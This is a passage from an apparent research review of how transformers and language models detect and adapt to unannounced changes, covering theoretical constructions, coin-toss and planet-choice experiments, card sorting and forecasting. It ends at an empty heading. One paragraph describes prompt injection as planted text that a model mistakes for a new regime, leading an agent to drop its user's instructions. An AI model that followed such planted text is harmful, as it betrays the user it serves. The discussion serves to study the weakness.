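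The clearest example is a string of 512 digits without any switch, given to an LSTM that had trained on PTW strings of 256 digits. In training, a switch was most likely at step 128. The LSTM lost most of its accuracy around step 128 and again around step 384, another multiple of 128. These were false alarms that reflected the timing of switches in its training data. The transformer instead predicted poorly from step 256 onwards, beyond the length of its training strings. All the networks got worse as the strings grew longer, up to 4,096 digits, but the LSTMs declined least.

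An agent's working session can also be longer, steadier or more turbulent than its training sequences. These results suggest that the agent will then be too quick to conclude that a change has happened if changes were common in training, and too slow if they were rare.

### A change detector built from attention

The experiments of 2023 showed that transformers can learn to follow switches, but not how a transformer could do the calculation. Dudley and colleagues answer this by building one on paper. Their problem is a little richer than zeros and ones. Each observation is a pair: a list of numbers x and a result y. For example, x could hold the size of a request and the time of day, and y the response time. The result is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise,

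y = w₁·x + noise up to the change point, and y = w₂·x + noise after it.

The transformer sees the pairs so far and a new x, and has to predict y. It knows neither the two sets of weights nor the change point. As in Adams and MacKay's method, the best prediction is an average over all the possible change points. For each candidate k, one fits the weights to the data after k to get a prediction m(k), which then counts according to the probability α(k) that the change really came at k:

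prediction = Σ over k of α(k) × m(k).

A transformer consists of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* take weighted averages of information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a small conventional network then processes the result at each position separately. Dudley and colleagues show that four such layers are enough to get arbitrarily close to the best prediction.

**Layer 1 computes running totals.** One attention head averages all the observations so far by giving them equal weight. The small network then multiplies this average by the number of observations to get a total. For the calendar tool that succeeded 50 times and then failed twice, the average is 0.96 and the total is 50 successes. In the regression problem, the layer keeps totals of the products of the inputs with each other, the inputs with the results, and the results with themselves.

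**Layer 2 isolates the calls since each possible change point.** For every candidate change point, one head fetches the total at that point, and the small network subtracts it from the latest total. The calendar tool had 50 successes after 50 calls and still has 50 after 52, so the difference is zero successes in two calls. If the change came right after call 50, those two failed calls are the whole record of the new regime.

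**Layers 3 and 4 combine the candidates' predictions.** They use the totals for each segment to compute each candidate's best-fitting weights, its prediction m(k), and how well the candidate explains the data. They turn that measure of how well each candidate explains the data into a probability α(k), then multiply each prediction by its probability and add up the results. These steps need no further attention, because everything they use is already at the position where the model makes its prediction.

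One step of the written proof needs a repair. It scores each candidate change point only on the data after the change, and wrongly assumes that the terms for the earlier data cancel out. They don't, because each candidate assigns different observations to the old regime. If the change came after call 51, for instance, the first failure came from the healthy tool, which counts against that candidate. But layer 2 has already fetched the totals for the earlier data, so later layers could compute the missing terms in the same way.

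The theorem also assumes that a change has already happened, since all its candidate times for the change are in the past. But an agent with two failed calls mainly needs to know whether anything has changed. Adding "no change so far" as another candidate would take little computation, because it needs only the latest total with nothing subtracted.

### Why the number of heads grows

Layer 2 needs a separate head for each candidate change point because each head returns a single weighted average. To fetch the total at position 14, a head has to put nearly all its weight on that position. If it spread its weight over several positions, it would return a blend of their totals, and the subtraction would no longer isolate a segment. The layer also needs one head for the latest total, so if the change must lie between steps 10 and 20, the construction uses 12 heads. If the change point is known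 exactly, the transformer needs only one head and doesn't have to weigh candidates.

For an agent, this would quickly become impractical. A record of 1,000 tool calls with no hint about the change point would need about 1,000 heads in one layer, while GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 12 per layer. Dudley and colleagues prove that this many heads are enough, but they don't prove that fewer would fail. A transformer might be able to consider fewer candidate change points, such as every tenth call, and lose only a little accuracy. A large model that handles changes well over a long context probably does something similar.

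### How closely trained transformers match the optimum

Dudley and colleagues then trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on the two-segment problem, without building in any of the construction. Each sequence had 30 pairs, and in training the change came at a random point between steps 10 and 20. In the test it always came at step 12, so that a model that assumed a change near the middle of that range would do badly. They averaged the errors at each step over 5,000 test sequences.

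The transformers received different information about the change. Some received the exact change point in advance, some received it only once it had passed, some received the range in which it could occur, and some received nothing. At the change, the errors of all except the first group jumped well above those of a predictor with no data, because they were still using the regression weights from before the change. Transformers given the change point just afterwards recovered after one step. The rest took several more observations to adapt, as does the best possible predictor. Those given the range closely tracked the Bayesian average over candidate change points, and those given the exact point matched a regression on data from the current regime alone.

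The uninformed transformers also predicted a little worse before the change, because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened. A transformer informed that nothing would change until step 12 could rely fully on the old regime until then. A detector's threshold controls the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, but here training set the balance.

Giving a transformer the range in which the change would occur, from 10 to 20, made no difference. The change fell within that range in every training sequence, so the transformers that weren't given the range had learned it anyway. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has not had such training on when changes tend to occur.

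In a variation, the new weights were nearly the opposite of the old ones, so the old data was still useful after the change. The trained transformer used it and matched a Bayesian predictor that knew how the two regimes were related. The theoretical construction cannot do this because it treats the regimes as unrelated. The results also held for a harder task with sequences of 40 observations, where each observation depends on the one before.

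The theory covers only a single change and linear relationships, and it shows that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them. The experiments suggest that training finds an equally good solution, though not necessarily the same four steps. They have no control sequences without a change, because every training and test sequence contains exactly one. Genewein and colleagues' PTW strings are better in this respect because half of them never switch.

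### Forgetting as a substitute for detection

When the target drifts instead of jumping, a model can do well by giving old data less weight. Standard attention has no fixed rule for this. Some newer designs, such as RetNet and Mamba-2, build forgetting in. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyse a simple version called *gated linear attention*. It keeps a running summary S of everything it has read and updates it by

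new S = λ × old S + contribution of the latest item,

where the forgetting factor λ is at most 1. With λ = 1, all items count equally, which is plain linear attention. With λ = 0.9, an item's influence falls to 35% after ten more items and to 12% after twenty.

They study a regression problem in which the hidden weights shrink slightly and receive a random push at every step. They derive the exact prediction error for a one-layer model. In the special cases they examine, the error is lowest at some λ below 1. When λ is 1, the model averages in examples from when the weights were different, and when λ is too small, it has too few examples to learn from. They also prove that an idealised form of training gives the model the best possible weights for a given λ. Dudley and colleagues' theory lacks this kind of guarantee, although the proof here is for a much simpler model.

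In simulations with 100 examples per sequence, the best λ was again below 1, and models with more layers had lower errors. Qin and colleagues suggest that stacked layers can follow the drift at several speeds at once. A single layer also beat two classical adaptive filters, but the researchers used the same filter settings for every speed of drift, so better-tuned filters might well have done better.

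The theory is less relevant to telling change from noise than it may seem, because results in the problem contain no measurement noise. Every surprise is due to drift or to too few examples. The theory also uses one constant factor λ throughout, so it handles sudden jumps poorly, like any constant learning rate. In the original design, the model computes a new factor for every item, so it could in principle forget quickly at a jump and slowly the rest of the time.

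Qin and colleagues also replaced the attention in GPT-2 small and trained the model to classify the sentiment of short texts from examples. The model was more accurate with λ = 0.9 than with plain linear attention, and they attribute the gain to changes over time in real data. That explanation is doubtful because the examples are separate reviews, presumably in no meaningful order. Forgetting may help the model in some other way.

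### Language models that learned from ordinary text

Language models are trained mostly to predict text, which also changes without notice. A document can switch topic, speaker or style from one sentence to the next. By the log-loss argument, a model that predicts text well should have learned something about following such switches. Finding out whether this carries over to other sequences requires experiments.

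*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes encouraging results with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state moves between a few possibilities and each state produces its own mix of outputs. Given one long sequence, language models' predictions approach the best possible as the context grows, and often beat standard algorithms that work from the same data. Nobody has yet established how the models do this. The hidden states also recur, so a long sequence has many changes to learn from, while an agent whose tool breaks for the first time has no earlier examples of that change.

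In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) examined a single large change. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, 1,000 numbers scattered around 300 with a standard deviation of 100, followed by numbers scattered around 700 with the same standard deviation. The model represents each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so its next-token probabilities directly show the distribution it predicts.

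The centre of the predicted distribution moved quickly to 700. Its width grew at first, suggesting greater uncertainty about the next number, and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value. That is about 150 numbers if the count includes the commas between them.

Sarfati and colleagues compare this with an "ideal observer" and find that the model adapts much faster. Their observer assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging distribution, so it averages all the numbers so far. After 100 numbers from the new regime, which are around 700, it still predicts about 336. After 1,000, it predicts 500, with a standard deviation of 224. Any method that gives less weight to older numbers would beat this observer. The comparison shows that the model does not treat its whole context as one regime, but it does not show that the model adapts efficiently.

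An observer that allows for changes sets a much stricter standard. The average moved by four standard deviations, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 4²/2 = 8 nats per number (a nat is the unit of evidence with natural logarithms). For one false alarm in 1,000 numbers, the delay law requires only 6.9 nats. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 and the next number is exactly 700. If the observer knows what the new regime would look like, the probability of a change rises to 75% after that number and to more than 99.9% after a second 700.

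The observer hardly needs the large advantage of knowing the new regime in advance here. If it knows the standard deviation and considers any new average between 0 and 999 equally likely, one value of 700 makes a change 43% probable, and two make it 99.9% probable. One or two numbers are therefore enough whether or not it knows the new regime. The model shifts its average quickly and may come fairly close to the observer's speed.

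It is harder to justify how slowly the width returns to normal. Starting afresh justifies some extra width, because a few numbers aren't enough to estimate the spread accurately. But an observer that estimated both the average and the standard deviation from scratch would predict a distribution only about 19% too wide after 10 numbers, 8% after 20 and 3% after 50. A model that needs 150 numbers or more keeps its predictions too wide long after it has enough data to narrow them.

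Sarfati and colleagues also ran a sequence of ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, alternating between the two regimes. The model adapted to the later switches faster, and its predictions widened less during the transition. This is early evidence from one model and one pair of regimes. A model that forgot at a constant rate would respond to the ninth switch exactly as it did to the first, so this model seems to have learned from its context that switches happen, that the same two regimes keep returning, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the later switches all returned to a regime already in the context. Switching to a new average each time would show whether the model had learned about the hazard rate itself.

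### Forgetting or detecting?

Other tests of language models, from 2025, used much shorter sequences. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models a record of 100 coin tosses. The coin landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25% of the time after that. They compared each model's predictions with those of a simple rule that counts heads and tails but multiplies the old counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1 the rule never forgets. With a smaller γ, once the rule has been running for a while, it becomes

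new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest toss,

where heads count as 1 and tails as 0. The learning rate is therefore 1 − γ. The table gives the fitted values, and the effect that a single tail would have on the fitted rule if its estimate stood at the correct 75%.

| Model | Fitted γ | Learning rate | Estimate of heads after one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.69 | 23% |
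| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 52% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.09 | 68% |

One tail is weak evidence of a change, because this coin lands tails about once every four tosses. An observer that has counted 50 tosses and considers a change unlikely should lower its estimate of the chance of heads by only a percentage point or two. According to the delay law, detecting the change takes about 13 tosses if one false alarm per 1,000 tosses is acceptable. A rule with γ = 0.31 reacts within a toss or two, but it reacts the same way to every stray tail.

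Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, generally forget faster. Their table supports this for Gemma and Llama but shows the opposite for Mistral, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a general pattern.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) fitted a similar rule to versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They used a loaded die whose favoured face changed after 50 of 100 rolls, and numbers with a standard deviation of 1 whose average dropped from 2 to −2. All the fitted discount factors were again clearly below 1, and the models' predictions stayed close to the rule's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models systematically discount older evidence.

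This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a factor below 1 does not show that a model forgets at a steady rate. On a sequence with a change in the middle, even Adams and MacKay's method would get a factor below 1. It counts all the data equally until the change and then drops the old data, and a rule with some forgetting matches that better than a rule with none. Neither team tested whether a change detector could explain its results. For the models with very low factors in the table, however, steady and excessive forgetting is the more likely explanation, because a detector's estimate would not swing with every toss.

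Zhang and colleagues offer one sign that a model detects the change. They used a program to sort the 100 steps into two groups based on the model's internal activity at each step, without giving the program the location of the change. The groups matched the steps before and after the change almost perfectly. However, the observations themselves look different after the change, so activity that reflected only the latest few inputs would probably split in much the same way.

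A run without a change would help to separate the two explanations. If a model forgets steadily, its memory stays short and its predictions keep fluctuating however long the regime lasts, whereas a detector's predictions settle as evidence accumulates. The results so far are mixed. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, the predictions came close to the true distribution after about 100 numbers and stayed there until the switch, which requires a fairly long memory. *BayesBench* (2026) tested models on 100 tosses of coins whose bias never changed. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' were often much closer to 0% or 100% than the tosses justified. Such extreme predictions could come from giving too much weight to recent runs of heads or tails. But the prompt asked the models to predict the next toss, so they may instead have been confidently naming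 the more likely side.

*Learning Source Structure* cites earlier work that also counts against a purely Bayesian account. That work derived a condition that every Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data carries no information, and found that language models violate it.

All these models are small by current standards; the largest in the switching experiments has 8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues could not apply the method directly to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because it requires the model's probabilities for each possible next token. But size may not be the main factor. In their tests on coins with a fixed bias, models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters learned from the tosses about equally well, and the largest was, if anything, slightly worse.

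### What carries over to agents

The transformer's design probably wouldn't stop an agent from noticing a broken tool. Small transformers can learn to weigh possible change points almost perfectly, and an agent's observations are often more revealing than coin tosses. Genewein and colleagues point out that changes can be easier to detect in complex data. In a system that plays many video games, a single frame often identifies the game. Similarly, an unfamiliar error message may reveal more than several ordinary failures.

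The greater difficulty is that training fixes what the model expects. No one chooses a hazard rate for a tool such as a calendar service, so whatever the model has learned about how often things change comes from its training text and any later training on tasks. The tools in those tasks may have been more or less reliable than the ones it now uses. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found a similar dependence in large forecasting models, whose accuracy on new data was highly sensitive to how closely it resembled their training data.

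More varied training may help. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that as models were trained on more diverse mixtures of tasks, they moved from recognising the particular tasks they had seen to inferring new ones from the wider family. Similarly, a model trained on many kinds of breakdown, at many different rates, might estimate the rate from its context instead of assuming one. Training would also have to include long stretches without any change, or the model would learn to always expect a change soon.

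Genewein and colleagues suggest that quick adaptation to the latest text may also explain why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. A model that has learned to follow unannounced switches can mistake a planted passage for the start of a new regime. An agent that gets faster at dropping outdated assumptions might therefore also drop its user's instructions more readily, unless it also treats the source of a message as evidence.

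Finally, all these experiments concern prediction, where the next observation arrives whatever the model does. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) therefore treats Qin and colleagues' theory as adjacent to the study of agents that learn from reward. An agent's choices determine what it observes, so a model can predict changes well and still choose badly when it has to act. If an agent gives up on a calendar tool after two failures, it gets no more evidence about the tool and may never find out that it was working again a minute later. If it keeps calling the tool, it gets that evidence, but every failed call takes time.

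## Do language models cling to a choice after it stops paying?

*Reversal learning* is a standard psychological test for a player who learns only from the results of its own choices. The player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays more often. At some point the experimenter swaps their odds without telling the player. Payouts are random, so the better option sometimes loses and the worse one sometimes wins.

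*Win-stay* is the share of wins after which the player repeats its choice, and *lose-shift* is the share of losses after which it changes. Researchers usually measure perseveration by counting how many times in a row the player picks the previously favoured option after the swap. An agent's lose-shift is 100% if it switches calendar tools after every failure and zero if it never switches away from a broken one.

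### Two planets that trade places

Wang, Ward and Zhang gave a version of this test to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026). The model plays a space explorer who chooses between planets E and V 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. In one hidden state, E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. In another, the rates are reversed, and in a third, each planet wins half the time. The prompt states that the better planet may change several times and that even the better planet can lose. The model sees all its earlier choices and results, and must answer with a single letter and no explanation.

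The state changes once the model has picked the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 choices if it hasn't. The target is the better planet or, when the two are equal, the one that was worse before. On the fixed schedule, the states repeat in order: E better, both equal, V better. On the random schedule, each of the other two states is equally likely to come next. Each model played each schedule 200 times. The human figures come from another study, so they are only a rough reference.

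| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (choices) | Regret after a switch (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
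| Humans | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models respond strongly to wins but too weakly to losses.

The two planets' win rates always add up to 100%, so tossing a coin would win 125 times on average. An agent that always knew the better planet would win only about 160 to 175 times. Humans won just 12 more times than a coin toss would. Gemini-3-Flash won nearly as often as humans on the random schedule, though it switched planets after losses less than half as often. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than a coin toss on the fixed schedule.

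DeepSeek-V3.2's 84 wins are stranger, because an agent that picked one planet at the start and never left it would win roughly 100 to 115 times under the rules as described. Its planet would keep becoming the good one again. To win only 84 times, a player has to be on the worse planet nearly whenever there is one. This could happen if it switches so late that the new planet is about to turn bad. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this, and the figure deserves some caution.

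### How much of this is rigidity?

Ignoring a loss is often correct in this game. Suppose a model is 90% sure that E is the 80% planet, and divides the other 10% equally between the two remaining states. After one loss on E, the probability that E is better falls to 73% and the probability that V is better rises only to 16%, so the model should stay with E. After a second loss in a row, the probabilities are 45% for E and 40% for V, but allowing for a further change between the losses makes V slightly more likely. After a third loss, they are 18% for E and 66% for V.

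A good player therefore leaves after two or three losses in a row. In this game, an agent that always waited for two would shift after roughly 35% of its losses, and one that waited for three would shift after roughly 18%. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 fall between these rates, so their lose-shift rates alone are not evidence of rigidity. DeepSeek-V3.2 looks rigid, because its rate corresponds to waiting for seven or eight losses in a row, and the chance of seven straight losses on an 80% planet is about 1 in 78,000.

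The human players may have shifted too readily. Each wrong choice counts as 60 coins of regret, so they made about six wrong choices after a switch. They first left the old planet after about three wrong choices, so the other three or so came from going back to it. Gemini-3-Flash took longer to leave but made about five wrong choices per switch on the random schedule.

The rule for switching states also penalizes fast learners. A model that finds the target right away will trigger a switch within ten choices, so it goes through at least 24 switches in a game, compared with 15 for a model that never finds the target. The better a model does, the sooner it loses the planet it has found, so its total wins understate how quickly it learns.

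Wang and colleagues found longer perseveration on the random schedule for all three models, and suggest that the models treat volatility as a reason to commit more strongly. This is doubtful because of how they count perseveration. On the fixed schedule, the better planet is always a different one from last time, but on the random schedule, the same planet is better, then equal, then better again in a quarter of cases. Staying with that planet is then the right choice, but it still counts as perseveration.

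The count also continues past the end of a segment until the model first changes planet, so DeepSeek-V3.2 can average 19.6 even though no segment lasts more than 16 choices. If Gemini-3-Flash responded to real reversals as it did on the fixed schedule, runs of about 18 choices in the remaining quarter of cases would explain its whole increase. The regret figures support this explanation. With a quarter fewer real reversals, regret should fall by a quarter, to about 303 coins for Gemini-3-Flash and 344 for GPT-5.2, and the measured values are 317 and 369.

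### Learning from wins and from losses

Wang and colleagues also fitted a simple learning rule to the choices. The rule gives each planet a value between −1 (always loses) and 1 (always wins). It updates the chosen planet's value as the forgetting rule for coin tosses does, except that the learning rate can differ between wins and losses. An extended version also moves the other planet's value in the opposite direction, which suits a game where one planet is good when the other is bad. The table gives the fitted rates for the fixed schedule.

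| Player | Simple rule: wins | Simple rule: losses | Extended rule: wins | Extended rule: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

An 80% planet has a true value of 0.6. Under the simple rule, a single loss lowers a player's estimate from 0.6 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.18 for Gemini-3-Flash and −0.61 for humans. The effect on behaviour also depends on how strictly a player follows these estimates. The fits suggest that the models nearly always chose the planet with the higher estimated value, while humans did so less consistently.

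Wang and colleagues warn against treating these rates as psychological constants. The rule does not represent hidden states, so a player that recognised a reversal and switched at once would appear to have a very high learning rate. They recommend comparing players within one version of the rule, but even those comparisons can change with the version. Gemini-3-Flash learns equally fast from wins and losses under the simple rule, but more than twice as fast from wins under the extended one. The only clear result under both versions is that DeepSeek-V3.2 learns almost nothing from losses.

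Older models showed a similar imbalance in games where nothing changed. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude-1.2 play slot machines with fixed win rates of 25% or 75%. Its fitted learning rate was 0.86 for results better than expected and 0.08 for worse ones. Seven other models also showed this imbalance, and humans do too, though less strongly. The imbalance disappeared when the prompt described someone else choosing the machines.

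The imbalance may be a good strategy in such games. Schubert and colleagues also found it in networks trained specifically to win as much as possible in them. When win rates are fixed, a loss on a machine known to be good is always noise, and ignoring it avoids a pointless switch. The same habit leads to more losses once the machines can swap win rates.

### Four slot machines that drift

An option can also lose its lead gradually. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, using four slot machines over 300 rounds. The machines' average payouts start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. In every round, each average moves slightly towards 50 and also shifts randomly, with a variance of 2.8. Individual payouts vary around the machine's current average with a variance of 4. Under the formula for drifting values, a player should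 move its estimate of a machine's average roughly halfway towards each new payout from that machine. The three machines it isn't playing are harder to follow, because it sees nothing of their drift unless it tries them.

Zhang and colleagues compared how the same models played when they had to answer immediately and when they could think first. They changed the prompt for three models and the amount of reasoning for two models with built-in reasoning. Each version played the game 15 times. Thirty-one people had played the same game in an earlier experiment. Regret is the number of points lost compared with choosing the highest-paying machine in every round.

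| Player | Regret with little or no thinking | Regret with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | 2,473 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 |
| Humans | – | 1,509 |

Thinking reduced regret by 31% to 59%, and the better thinking models did not differ significantly from humans. All of them except GPT-4o-mini beat UCB, a standard algorithm for slot-machine problems, which lost 2,308 points.

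UCB assumes that payouts never change, and the models may have started with the same assumption. Their tendency to pick the machine with the best average so far peaked around round 50, as UCB's did, while humans were steadier. Zhang and colleagues interpret the peak as early overcommitment that the models corrected only after a lot of evidence. The prompt may have contributed, because it described the rewards as uncertain over time but did not mention that the averages would drift.

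They also fitted a choice rule that separates two reasons for picking a machine besides its estimated payout: having just played it and being unsure about it. Humans behaved as if the machine they had just played were worth about 5.5 points more than its estimate. This preference for repeating is no handicap here, because payouts drift slowly and the best machine in one round is usually still the best in the next. Thinking reduced the preference in four of the five models.

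Humans also gave a small bonus to machines they were unsure about, while every model penalized them, with or without thinking. But this fit also estimated a large penalty for UCB, which seeks out uncertain options by design. The estimate therefore probably reflects how rarely a player returned to neglected machines, whatever the reason.

Thinking did not help in every game. In games with two unchanging machines and only ten rounds, it raised the regret of three of the five models. DeepSeek-V3's regret rose from 10.9 to 16.6 points. A model loses points when it tries the other machine, and ten rounds leave little time to earn them back. With 300 rounds on two unchanging machines, thinking helped again.

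### Card sorting: a changing rule and honest feedback

The rewards from Schubert and colleagues' slot machines are noisy, but the odds don't change. The planet task and the drifting slot machines have both noise and change, so a model that sticks with an old choice may be treating a change as bad luck, or it may have trouble abandoning a choice at all. Card sorting has changes but no noise, so it can test separately whether a model has trouble abandoning a choice.

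In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols, and has to work out which of these counts. After each match, the player learns whether it was correct. Later the rule changes silently. The feedback is never random, so a player who knows the rule and reads the cards correctly needs only one "incorrect" to be certain of a change. (Ye's test of agents with unreliable tools borrows this idea.)

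Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 Pro and Claude-3.5 Sonnet with 64 cards, changing the rule after ten correct matches in a row. When the models reasoned step by step about text descriptions of the cards, they completed 4.6 to 5.0 rules on average, against 4.7 for humans. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that six open models answered only 27% to 44% of 102 text cards correctly. A player who picked one attribute and never changed would get about a third right. Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, and the models did not improve as they saw more cards under the new rule.

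The main difference is that de Langis and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering. When Hao and colleagues also tried this, their models completed only 0.3 to 0.5 rules on average with text. These scores are low mostly because the models had trouble finding the first rule, which changes only after ten correct answers in a row. Of the 30 runs, 12 reached a change. None of those 12 completed a second rule, and the error counts imply that the models kept applying the old one to more than half of the remaining cards. So without reasoning, these models did cling to the old rule, even though the feedback was unambiguous.

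Hao and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised a famous test. The results hardly changed when the researchers disguised the test as a classification of alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers.

### Newer models, and the trouble with pictures

The best evidence comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), because it tested ten newer models with reasoning switched on, using both text and images. The rule changes after five correct matches in a row. A model's score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it needed, or zero if it never finished. The first guess after a change is usually wrong, so most rules take at least six guesses. An average score of about 0.83, or five divided by six, is therefore nearly perfect.

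The table shows the harder version, which adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. The last two columns give the share of choices that followed a rule the feedback had already excluded, counting only choices made when there was such a rule.

| Player | Score, text | Score, images | Excluded rule, text | Excluded rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1% | 0% |
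| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.83 | 0.08 | 1% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0% | 35% |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.10 | 0.06 | 21% | 42% |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.31 | 0.08 | 68% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.07 | 51% | 79% |

Eleven people who could see their earlier answers, as the models could, scored 0.83 with text and 0.81 with images. Seven of the ten models came close to the human score with text and almost never returned to an excluded rule. Each model's score comes from only three runs per version, but a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-235B is unlikely to be chance. Reasoning alone was not enough for the bottom three models. GLM 4.5V scored 0.77 with three possible rules but only 0.31 with four.

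The results for images are harder to interpret. A model that misreads a card can apply the right rule and still receive "incorrect". This makes the feedback seem partly random, which adds noise to a test designed to have none. Haznitrama and colleagues found that most of the weaker models' errors with images came after they had already found the right rule, as one would expect if misread cards led them to abandon it.

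Hao and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Claude-3.5 Sonnet described every card correctly in a separate check and completed 4.8 rules from images when it reasoned. GPT-4o, which nearly always counted six cards when there were five, completed 2.5. Gemini-1.5 Pro also made some mistakes in the check and completed 2.9.

Ambiguous cards also create doubt. If the card shows two red triangles and the player matches it to two green triangles, "correct" could mean that the rule is shape or number. A player with the wrong idea can be right several times by luck, and the eventual error then looks like another rule change. Haznitrama and colleagues built versions of the harder test with no ambiguous cards, with only the first card under each rule ambiguous, and with all the later ones ambiguous. Two card-sorting tests can therefore differ greatly in difficulty even if they change the rule equally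 often.

The instructions also affect the results. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would never combine two attributes. Without that sentence, Gemini-1.5 Pro completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, while Claude-3.5 Sonnet dropped only from 5.0 to 4.7. Haznitrama and colleagues told their models that an incorrect answer meant either a mistake or a changed rule, and de Langis and colleagues told theirs that the rule would change. Neither study therefore tests whether a model would consider a rule change without being told about the possibility.

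### Is the noise the problem?

GPT-5 sorted cards almost perfectly, while its successor GPT-5.2 did no better than chance on the planets' fixed schedule. The gap may come from how much each model could reason. GPT-5 could reason at length before each card, but GPT-5.2 had to answer with one letter, and Hao and colleagues' results show that this difference alone can determine whether a model succeeds. The gap may also come from the feedback, if strong models drop an old choice easily when the feedback is conclusive but struggle when any single loss could be chance.

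Letting models reason in the planet game would help separate the explanations, as would making the card-sorting feedback wrong one time in five. The planet game also needs a control in which nothing changes, to show how often models abandon a good planet after a run of bad luck.

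## Do language models chase noise when nothing has changed?

Forecasting experiments can show how a model reacts to chance alone, which the planet game can't. The model sees a series of numbers and predicts the next ones, while the rule that produces the series stays the same. Any revision to its predictions that is larger than the rule justifies is a response to noise.

### How forecasts reveal overreaction

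The usual test compares two forecasts of the same future value, one made before the latest observation and one made after it. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the actual value minus the second forecast. If the forecaster used the latest observation correctly, the revision does not predict the error. If upward revisions tend to be followed by values below the second forecast, the revisions were too large.

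Suppose an agent tracks how far a search service's response time is from its long-run average. The *persistence* of the series is the share of a deviation that remains, on average, one step later. If persistence is 0.8 and a call takes 40 milliseconds longer than average, the next call is expected to take 32 milliseconds longer than average. The table shows three agents that had all expected an average response time before they saw the slow call.

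| New forecast | Revision | Average error | Error per unit of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +20 | +12 | +0.6 |
| 32 | +32 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | +40 | −8 | −0.2 |

The first agent underreacts, the second is right and the third overreacts. Real forecasts are noisier, so researchers collect many of them and fit the line error = a + b × revision. A negative slope b indicates overreaction.

How much a forecaster should revise a forecast depends on the persistence. If the persistence is 0, every deviation is gone by the next step, so the forecaster should ignore it. If it is 1, every deviation lasts, and the best forecast is the latest value.

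### Overreaction at every level of persistence

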